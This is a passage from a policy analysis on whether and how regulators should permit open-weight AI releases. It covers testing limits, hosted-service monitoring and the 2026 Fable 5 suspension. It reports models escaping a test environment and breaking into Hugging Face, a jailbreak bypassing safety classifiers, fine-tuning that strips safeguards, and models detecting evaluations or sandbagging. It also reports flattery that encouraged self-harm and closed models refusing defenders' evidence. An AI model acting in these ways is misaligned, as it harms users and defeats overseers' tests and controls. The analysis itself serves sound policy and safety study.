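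Fortune (2026) reported that the first signatories were 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. The number later passed 230. Many have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, and Meta and Mistral publish weights themselves. But OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, also signed. Anthropic did not sign. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and called for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

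Amodei and the signatories disagree most about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories can point to an incident from the same month, in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. Closed developers could reduce this problem by giving verified defenders models that refuse less. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a $200 monthly subscription cannot protect billions of devices, while small open models could check messages and logs on the devices themselves.

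Attackers benefit as well, and they often move faster. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the objection that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Some direct evidence supports this worry. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, but the fixes had not yet reached users, so an attacker could still exploit the flaws.

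Wrong refusal would harm some countries more than others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI models use. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large clusters of these chips. Most countries cannot train a leading model, so their alternative to open weights is to rent a foreign model.

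Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can also make the danger worse. If people lose legal access to open models and have no supervised alternative, they may turn to unofficial copies or to providers that Western regulators cannot reach. His evidence comes from related cases. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and 69% of organisations in one survey knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would evade a refusal to publish a new model. Weights that have never left the developer's servers are much harder to get than chips that are already on sale.

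He also thinks restrictions on weights don't address a more basic weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by training it further on ten harmful examples, using the training service the company sells to customers, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on an open model. This reduces the marginal risk of publication, since a closed model is less safe than it looks. But only the developer of a closed model can block that kind of training after learning of the attack.

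Gomes expects the displacement to be smaller if a government pairs restrictions with alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. The alternatives would also reduce the harm from a wrong refusal, because people would keep more of the model's benefits while they waited.

Refusal is easier to reverse than release, but some of its harms may last. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 US government review, warns that restrictions could slow research and push investment and talent abroad. Researchers who move abroad may not return if the regulator later permits release. To limit these harms, a regulator should give each refusal an end date and collect evidence in the meantime.

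### The mistakes people notice

People can see the victims of a wrong release, and journalists and legislators can ask who approved it. The people who lose from a wrong refusal may never know it, so the regulator may not hear from them. For example, founders who cannot afford a closed model may never start their company.

Drug approval has the same imbalance. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up the sedative thalidomide because she was not satisfied with the safety evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. People may also die when a reviewer delays a good drug by a year, but they are much harder to identify.

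Kelsey was also lucky to have a comparison, since other countries had approved the drug and the damage there showed that she was right. A regulator that refuses to let a developer publish a model may never get such proof, because if another country permits the same weights, copies also reach people in the country that refused.

Fear of blame can make a regulator much too strict. If it weighs visible harm ten times as heavily as unseen loss, it will act as if H were 1,000 instead of 100, and the highest risk it accepts will fall from 1.0% to 0.1%. It will then block every model with a risk between those figures, even though the public would be better off if they were released.

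But a regulator can also be biased towards release. A refusal imposes a large loss on one developer, which knows exactly what it has lost and can hire lobbyists. The signatories of the open letter have shown how quickly an industry can organise. At Davis-Besse, the NRC delayed a shutdown largely to spare the owner its cost. Harm from published weights may also be hard to trace to a particular model, especially after several people have modified it, so the regulator might escape blame for a wrong release. It is not obvious which pressure would be stronger for AI.

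### When a similar model is available anyway

Refusing a release prevents only its marginal risk, which is smaller if people can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton brought this idea into the debate on open models in 2023. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

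An equal model elsewhere reduces B as well as H. Suppose a model's benefit and harm would build up evenly over two years, but another developer will publish an equal model after four months. The regulator's decision then affects only one sixth of each. Immediate release at a risk of 2% is worth −0.17 instead of −1.02, so the mistake is much smaller. But a rival model does not by itself make a bad release good, because dividing B and H by the same number leaves B/(B + H) unchanged and the limit is still 1.0%.

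The limit changes if H and B shrink by different proportions. If the dangerous knowledge is already on the web but the model works in a neglected language, H might fall to 10 while B falls only to 0.5. The limit then rises to 4.8%, and the model with a 2% risk becomes worth releasing. The limit can also fall in cybersecurity, where the first few months may be the most dangerous because defenders have not yet repaired the flaws that the new model can find. If B falls to one sixth but H only to one half, the limit drops to 0.3%.

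How long a refusal delays the danger depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests of capability, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months.

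Estimates of the gap for particular models and skills are often longer. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, AISI found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for cyber on 16 October 2026 was six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

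A regulator worried about a specific danger needs to know how far a model trails the leading models in that area, because a general index may make the gap look too small. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in late July, only about three points behind the strongest closed model on its general index. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent leading models in cyber capabilities.

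AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A refusal that delays a dangerous release by six months could be valuable if defenders use those months well. But because the gap is short, a long trial can use up much of the time in which the regulator's decision matters. If a rival will publish an equal model in four months, a ten-week trial takes up more than half of that time.

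The gap also shows which refusals are likely to prevent much harm. Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models, and a US regulator cannot refuse them permission. If it blocks an American model no more capable than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, it prevents little harm and gives up that model's benefits. Blocking a model well ahead of both would prevent more harm.

However, earlier permissions partly create the gap, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If every regulator permits a release because it expects another to permit a similar one, they may all face a danger that each would have refused alone. A regulator should therefore give much more weight to an equivalent model that is already public than to one that a competitor may publish later.

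### How much evidence a refusal needs

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that governments should need extraordinary evidence to block a release. They should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than other available tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The essay reserves this test for mass-casualty or comparable harm. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, but he expected one eventually would.

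The requirement to compare a model with other tools fits the formula well, because H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent, but the burden of proof does not fit. If "clear evidence" means that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, the limit is 50%, which is correct only if H equals B. A catastrophe would be far worse than losing one model's benefits. With H at 100, a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous would pass the essay's test, even though releasing it would have an expected value of −9.1.

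A better argument for the essay's position starts from how rarely models are dangerous. A failed trial in the example is 18 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one. If only one model in 100,000 of a certain type is dangerous, a failure raises the risk to only about 0.02%, and the regulator should still allow the release. Extraordinary evidence would indeed be needed to justify refusing small models well behind the frontier. But if one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the same failure raises the risk to 1.8%, which is above the limit, so a regulator could refuse the model based on one reasonably accurate test.

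Officials could also justify any refusal by imagining a large enough disaster. If H is a million, the limit is about one in a million, and no developer could show that its model is that safe. Stout argues that a ban on open models would also protect a few large US companies from competition, which gives those companies a reason to encourage such fears. It makes sense to demand good evidence that a harm of the claimed size is possible and that a refusal would reduce it. Once a regulator has that evidence, it should be willing to act on a small probability.

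The essay's standard works better where the regulator can still step in. If H is 10 and the regulator can stop a hosted model after 5% of the harm has occurred, the limit is 66.7%. The regulator could then reasonably let the service run until the evidence showed that the model was probably dangerous.

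## What can be learned before release and what only use reveals

A regulator deciding whether to permit a release must estimate, mainly from tests, how likely the model is to be dangerous. Testers have a few weeks to examine one version of the model with the software available at the time, but people may go on using the published weights for years, in versions and with tools that the testers never saw.

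### What the regulator has to predict

A one-time decision has to be right about both the model the developer releases and the versions other people will make from it. It also has to allow for tools that do not exist yet, such as better software for guiding a model through long tasks, and for changes in the world's defences, which may improve or fall behind after the release.

Tse and colleagues want developers to consider where people will run a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. A release is unacceptable when the first three together could cause more harm than society can absorb, so the same model could be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next. They would judge a closed model with its provider's filters and monitoring in place, but an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it. An open model would therefore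 count as dangerous at a lower tested capability.

No test of a model can measure society's side of this comparison, which depends on factors such as how quickly organisations fix their software and whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying.

A regulator with continuing powers needs less foresight. It can license a hosted model for six months on evidence that is adequate for that period, then reassess the model if somebody builds a tool that makes it more dangerous. The NRC does something similar when an event at one reactor raises questions about others. Like the power to revoke, reassessment helps only with harm that builds up gradually.

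### Capability tests and outside testers

The most direct evidence comes from giving a model dangerous tasks and counting how many it completes. AISI compares models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could manage to others that need ten years' experience. It also uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

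UK AISI and CAISI published results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model as a service and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. That attempt matters more to a regulator than the average, because an attacker can run the model ten times and needs only one success.

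The two institutes called their assessment preliminary. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected company's network. But AISI thought its earlier study of open-weight models had slightly underestimated them, because it had not tuned its software to get the best out of each one.

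Outside experts can also look for weaknesses that a fixed set of tasks would miss, a practice known as red-teaming. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes red-teaming of OpenAI's newest closed model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got access on 26 October and four days later sent OpenAI its preliminary finding that an early version, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test, and released the model on 17 November.

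The versions with every safeguard on had refused these requests throughout, so the filters would have protected the public even without the repair. A published model might soon lose both protections, because whoever runs it can leave out the filters and train away the refusals.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Testing only the version that the developer ships misses much of the risk of an open-weight model, because users can alter it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that most technical reports on leading open-weight models include no tests of altered versions. The paper identifies only one developer, OpenAI, that reported training such a model to be harmful as a test before release. OpenAI published the weights of the two models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025.

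*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

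The researchers compared these versions with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model has "High" biological capability if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, so an altered gpt-oss that was no better than o3 would probably be below it too.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking training made little difference. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

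According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little biological capability to what was already public. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI did not give the other open models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Other limits could have hidden danger. The harmful training used a small, incomplete dataset, and the software around the model was fairly simple. The team did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some results had margins of error of several percentage points, and most of the tests were harmless substitutes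 for the tasks an attacker would perform.

Outsiders reviewed the method, though within narrow limits. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked under a non-disclosure agreement and was limited to suggesting changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met. The exception was a request for clear criteria for deciding when a model has High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not reveal them.

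Because of this gap, a regulator could not tell from the scores alone whether the model had passed comfortably or only just. METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider what might happen if a better-funded company retrained the model extensively and published the result.

In the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a shifting baseline and decided to release it without external oversight. The criticism about oversight is fair to the decision but not fully to the tests, since METR and SecureBio were both involved in them. The criticism about the baseline is harder to answer, because DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks and published no comparable tests, which shifted the baseline for the next release. Wallace and colleagues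 say that, because of such shifts, developers should also consider a model's absolute risk.

A similar study, Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), describes how the US company assessed Inkling, a model it released with open weights on 15 July. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and trained the model to bring out its most dangerous capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Unlike OpenAI's study, which looked only at test scores, this one also considered whether Inkling would be easier to misuse because people can customise it and give it images and sound. However, Inkling was not among the most capable models, so it was an easier case than a frontier model would be.

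### Three million clean trials

Even a perfect record in testing leaves room for rare failures. Suppose testers try n times to get dangerous help from a model and never succeed. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

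If a model fails at a rate of p, its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million clean trials. At that rate, a service that receives ten million requests a day would still average ten failures a day.

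The same reasoning shows that a small test can rule out little. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its short hacking tasks. By the exact formula, a model that failed all five could still have a success rate of up to 45% on that task. In the Chrome test, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. If the 41 flaws are a fair sample of their kind, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

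A regulator with continuing powers can use this arithmetic to control how fast a hosted service grows. If the model has handled n requests without a failure, and the regulator allows ten times as many in the next period, the upper limit of the estimate is about 30 failures in that period. The regulator can then count the actual failures before allowing more growth. This works only for failures that somebody would notice and that each do limited harm. A release permission doesn't allow such a check between stages, because it has to cover all future use at once.

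The bound also applies to the record of past releases. Özcan and colleagues warned in July 2025 that nobody should take the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence that open-weight models are safe. It is some evidence, but weak. In the earlier example, with H at 100, the highest acceptable risk was 1.0%. Bringing the upper bound down to that figure would take about 300 comparable releases without a catastrophe, and the releases are not comparable because the newer models are more capable.

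The larger problem is that attackers choose their requests deliberately rather than at random. Suppose one random request in ten million would expose a weakness. A tester who sends three million random requests will probably miss it. An attacker who uses the model's answers to work towards it may find it much sooner, then exploit it repeatedly and tell others. The failure rate for people who know the weakness is then close to 100%, whatever the rate was in testing.

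Attackers can also succeed by blind repetition. If the failure rate is 3/n, an attacker who makes n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So 1,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out a rate at which an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code, but would deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

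Test questions are often not independent, so a thousand rewordings of 20 questions may reveal little more than the original 20. Red-teamers avoid this problem by hunting for failures as an attacker would, but then the 3/n bound on the failure rate no longer applies. If a skilled team finds nothing in two weeks, the regulator learns that such a team probably needs more than two weeks, but not how often the model will fail or what thousands of people could find in a year.

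### Capability that appears after the test

A model can also turn out to be more capable than its test scores suggested, even if nobody changes its weights. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let leading models use much more computation than most tests allow, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million increased the average score on a set of very hard mathematics problems by 11.7 percentage points. Extra tokens added only 0.3 points on one software benchmark and one medical benchmark.

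Hacking was among the skills that kept improving with larger token budgets. All ten models tested on 71 hacking challenges were still gaining at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even this unusually generous test did not show the most they could do. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the latest models can do. Attackers can often afford more tokens than testers allow. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 at the developer's advertised price.

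A model's test score also depends on the software around it, which controls how the model uses tools, remembers earlier steps and checks its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested models on the same questions with different software and found that at least one model's scores differed by more than ten percentage points. The size and direction of the effect varied between models, and better models were not reliably less sensitive to it. A score from before release therefore describes the model with particular software, and somebody else may later write software that gets better results from it.

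Another AI model may make a model more capable after its release. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had strong models write software to guide weaker ones. Some of the weaker models went from poor to nearly perfect scores without any change to their weights. The gains were largest where the software could reduce the reasoning to fixed steps. A regulator that approves a model in 2026 cannot test it with software that a model from 2028 will write.

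These gains are too uneven for a regulator to add a fixed safety margin to every score. When Wallace and colleagues tried other ways of improving the hacking version of gpt-oss, none added more than four percentage points. Having several copies of the model vote on biology questions did not help.

A model may still contain dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to keep out. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one of the more durable protections for language models. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), a study of models that work with biological sequences instead of text, found that attackers might recover harmful capabilities despite the filtering. In one model, Evo 2, the internal signals still contained useful information about how dangerous a virus was. A regulator should therefore ask developers to test a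 filtered model after deliberately altering it, and not accept the filtering itself as proof that the knowledge is absent.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing also relies on a model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect detection would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each developer of closed models did better than its predecessors.

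Asking a model whether it is being tested shows that it can tell tests from real use, but not that it does so unprompted or acts on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. It is less clear what models do with this information. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that mention a test in their written reasoning often behave more safely. But when researchers added or removed such remarks in the reasoning of open-weight models, the answers changed little or not at all.

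*SayDo* (2026) tests how safely models control simulated robots. When the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that it might be in a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks, compared with 39% when it did not. The other two open-weight models showed a similar pattern, but the researchers found no systematic influence of such suspicion on outcomes. One model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the hazardous instruction. Suspicion may also be more common in tasks where the danger is obvious, which would produce the same gap.

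A test can be unusable simply because evaluators cannot tell whether the model would behave the same way in real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended, because the model seemed to recognise the test. A regulator that can decide only once would then have to refuse the model or permit it without that evidence. A regulator with continuing powers could let a hosted service begin on a small scale and compare how the model behaves in real use with how it behaved in the test.

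A model's good behaviour matters less for deliberate misuse of published weights, because an attacker can train the model to comply. The danger in that case is that the model hides what it can do by performing badly on purpose in tests. Training it hard on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is a partial check on this. Good behaviour matters a lot for accidents, since most people who download a model will use it largely unchanged.

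### What a hosted service reveals

The provider of a hosted model can record each request, the account that sent it and the answer. It can see that one customer has tried hundreds of versions of a forbidden request, or look up what an attacker asked in the weeks before an attack. It can also count how often something goes wrong among real users, who ask for things no tester thought of.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main closed models. After the update's release, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

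Usage records also have gaps. Tse and colleagues point out that a provider sees little of what customers do with a model's answers. An attacker can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and put them to different services. The records belong to the company, so a regulator learns from them only if the company shares them voluntarily or the law requires it to, as the NRC's rules do for events at nuclear plants.

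When other people run the weights on their own machines, the developer receives none of these records. A cloud company that offers the model to its customers may still keep logs, and the developer may have records from a hosted version it continues to run. But nobody collects all of them, and a person planning a crime has good reason to use a private machine, which gives them the same privacy that makes open weights attractive to a hospital.

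Developers and regulators can make up for a little of this loss. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar closed models, since people may be misusing the open ones in the same way. They also recommend examining altered versions that people post publicly and sharing reports of incidents. Researchers can sometimes tell from the weights whether one model descends from another, and some developers build hidden marks into their models. These methods can help identify a model once investigators have a copy or some of its output, but they do not reveal how people use it in private.

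### What outsiders learn from published weights

Supporters of open release reply that release itself produces evidence, because outsiders can study the model and attack it with the tools a criminal would use. Many more people can look for faults than could inside any one company, and they can publish what they find without permission. METR, by contrast, had to submit its review of gpt-oss to OpenAI before publication. It removed one reference at the company's request but did not change its conclusions.

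Some of this research helps regulators judge every kind of model. Li and colleagues mention a study of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, which found internal signs that the model can detect when it is being tested. Other researchers have altered such signals and found that the model's behaviour changed, which may lead to tests that a model cannot detect. AISI also relies on open weights for some of its safety research. Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for similar work (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

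Outsiders who have a model's weights mostly learn what it can do and how it works. A company that hosts a model can also see what people use it for. A laboratory can prove that an open model is capable of fraud without learning whether anyone is using it for fraud, how often, or against whom. To find that out, regulators have to wait for victims, police or security companies to report harm.

Much of the research also does not require publishing the newest model. Researchers can study weights that are already public, although findings from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. A developer can also give selected researchers full access before a general release. This produces evidence while the regulator can still refuse permission, but the developer usually chooses the researchers, and far fewer can study the model than after a general release. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling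 2 Small* (2026) announced that the company would offer its next model as a service first and publish the weights about a week later, once outside testing was complete. A week is long enough for a finding like SecureBio's, which took four days, but too short to reveal slow-building fraud or what a determined group could discover in six months.

Finding a weakness quickly matters because the developer may still be able to correct the model before release. When SecureBio reported the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI sent it updated versions a week later, before any customer had used the model. If researchers find a similar weakness in published weights, the developer can correct its next model and defenders can prepare. But the people most likely to exploit the weakness can read the researchers' report and keep using the old copy.

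## What a regulator can still do after release

Tests before release miss some dangers, so a regulator will sometimes want to stop a model that people are already using. In June 2026 the US government stopped two closed models around the world within hours. Companies that tried to withdraw published or leaked weights have been much less successful, because they could delete only their own copies.

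### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

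Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

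At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off two of its models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening and kept its other models running.

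The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group had more than 100 members. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to its most capable future models and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

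If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived, and the new classifier would have protected only those who chose to install it.

### Legal basis and criticism

Commerce used export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. Its letter was an "is informed" notice, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic had no such licence, so it had to stop. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

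The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality. Releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights, and Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

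Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. The existing rules also exempt software that is already widely disseminated. Weights that anyone may download would fit this exemption better than a hosted model, so the power that stopped Fable 5 might not apply to an open-weight model.

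The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product before safety. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also reported that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. On that evidence, the suspension prevented very little risk beyond what other models already posed.

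Even so, a regulator that can reverse its decision may be right to act on weak evidence. A pause of two and a half weeks does far less harm than a permanent refusal, and waiting for proof would give attackers more time. The stronger criticism is of the government's process, because it had published no threshold for when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result a licensing regime with no formal tests, imposed after customers had started to rely on the model. The NRC, by contrast, must state facts that justify an order and let the licensee demand a hearing.

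Without criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the order was about safety. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the government was attacking Anthropic or was just extreme about national security. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

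Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done under a statute with a fair and transparent process. It has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little extra work an attacker must do and how easily people can learn of it. The first measure is close to marginal risk, and Amazon's finding would score low on it, so the scale favours Anthropic. But if both sides had accepted any scale beforehand, a court or a journalist could have checked the government's decision against it.

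Shutting down a closed model may also send its users to open ones. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, see this as a direct response and argue that the shutdown taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. Z.ai almost certainly built the model before the order, so the timing is better evidence of good marketing than of a change in the market. Still, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), expected Chinese models to become an attractive back-up for some uses. If a government uses its power over closed models carelessly, more people could switch to models it cannot stop.

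### Attempts to withdraw weights

Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers and others it approved. Within weeks, someone had posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file directly from one another's computers. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Futurism wrote that the most likely source was someone Meta had given early access.

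Meta tried to limit the spread of its model's weights with copyright claims. On 20 March, a representative of Meta sent a notice asking GitHub, a large American site where programmers share code, to remove a repository called llama-dl (Meta, 2023). The representative alleged that most of the copies other users had made of it were also infringing, and GitHub applied the takedown to the whole network of 403 repositories. The takedown could not affect the torrent, which needs no central host, or the weights already on people's computers.

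Microsoft acted faster with WizardLM-2, which its researchers published in April 2024 and withdrew a few hours later. They had missed a required test for toxic output. Company rules required Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a news report that Slashdot quoted. According to Android Authority, the researchers said they had not released a model for months and did not know the new process.

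Several people downloaded WizardLM-2 and posted it again on GitHub and Hugging Face within a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The commercial host OctoAI had also put the model online for customers. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that the company kept offering it after Microsoft withdrew it, and ran its own toxicity tests. Hosts had little reason to remove WizardLM-2 because nobody had shown it to be dangerous. They might have cooperated more in an emergency.

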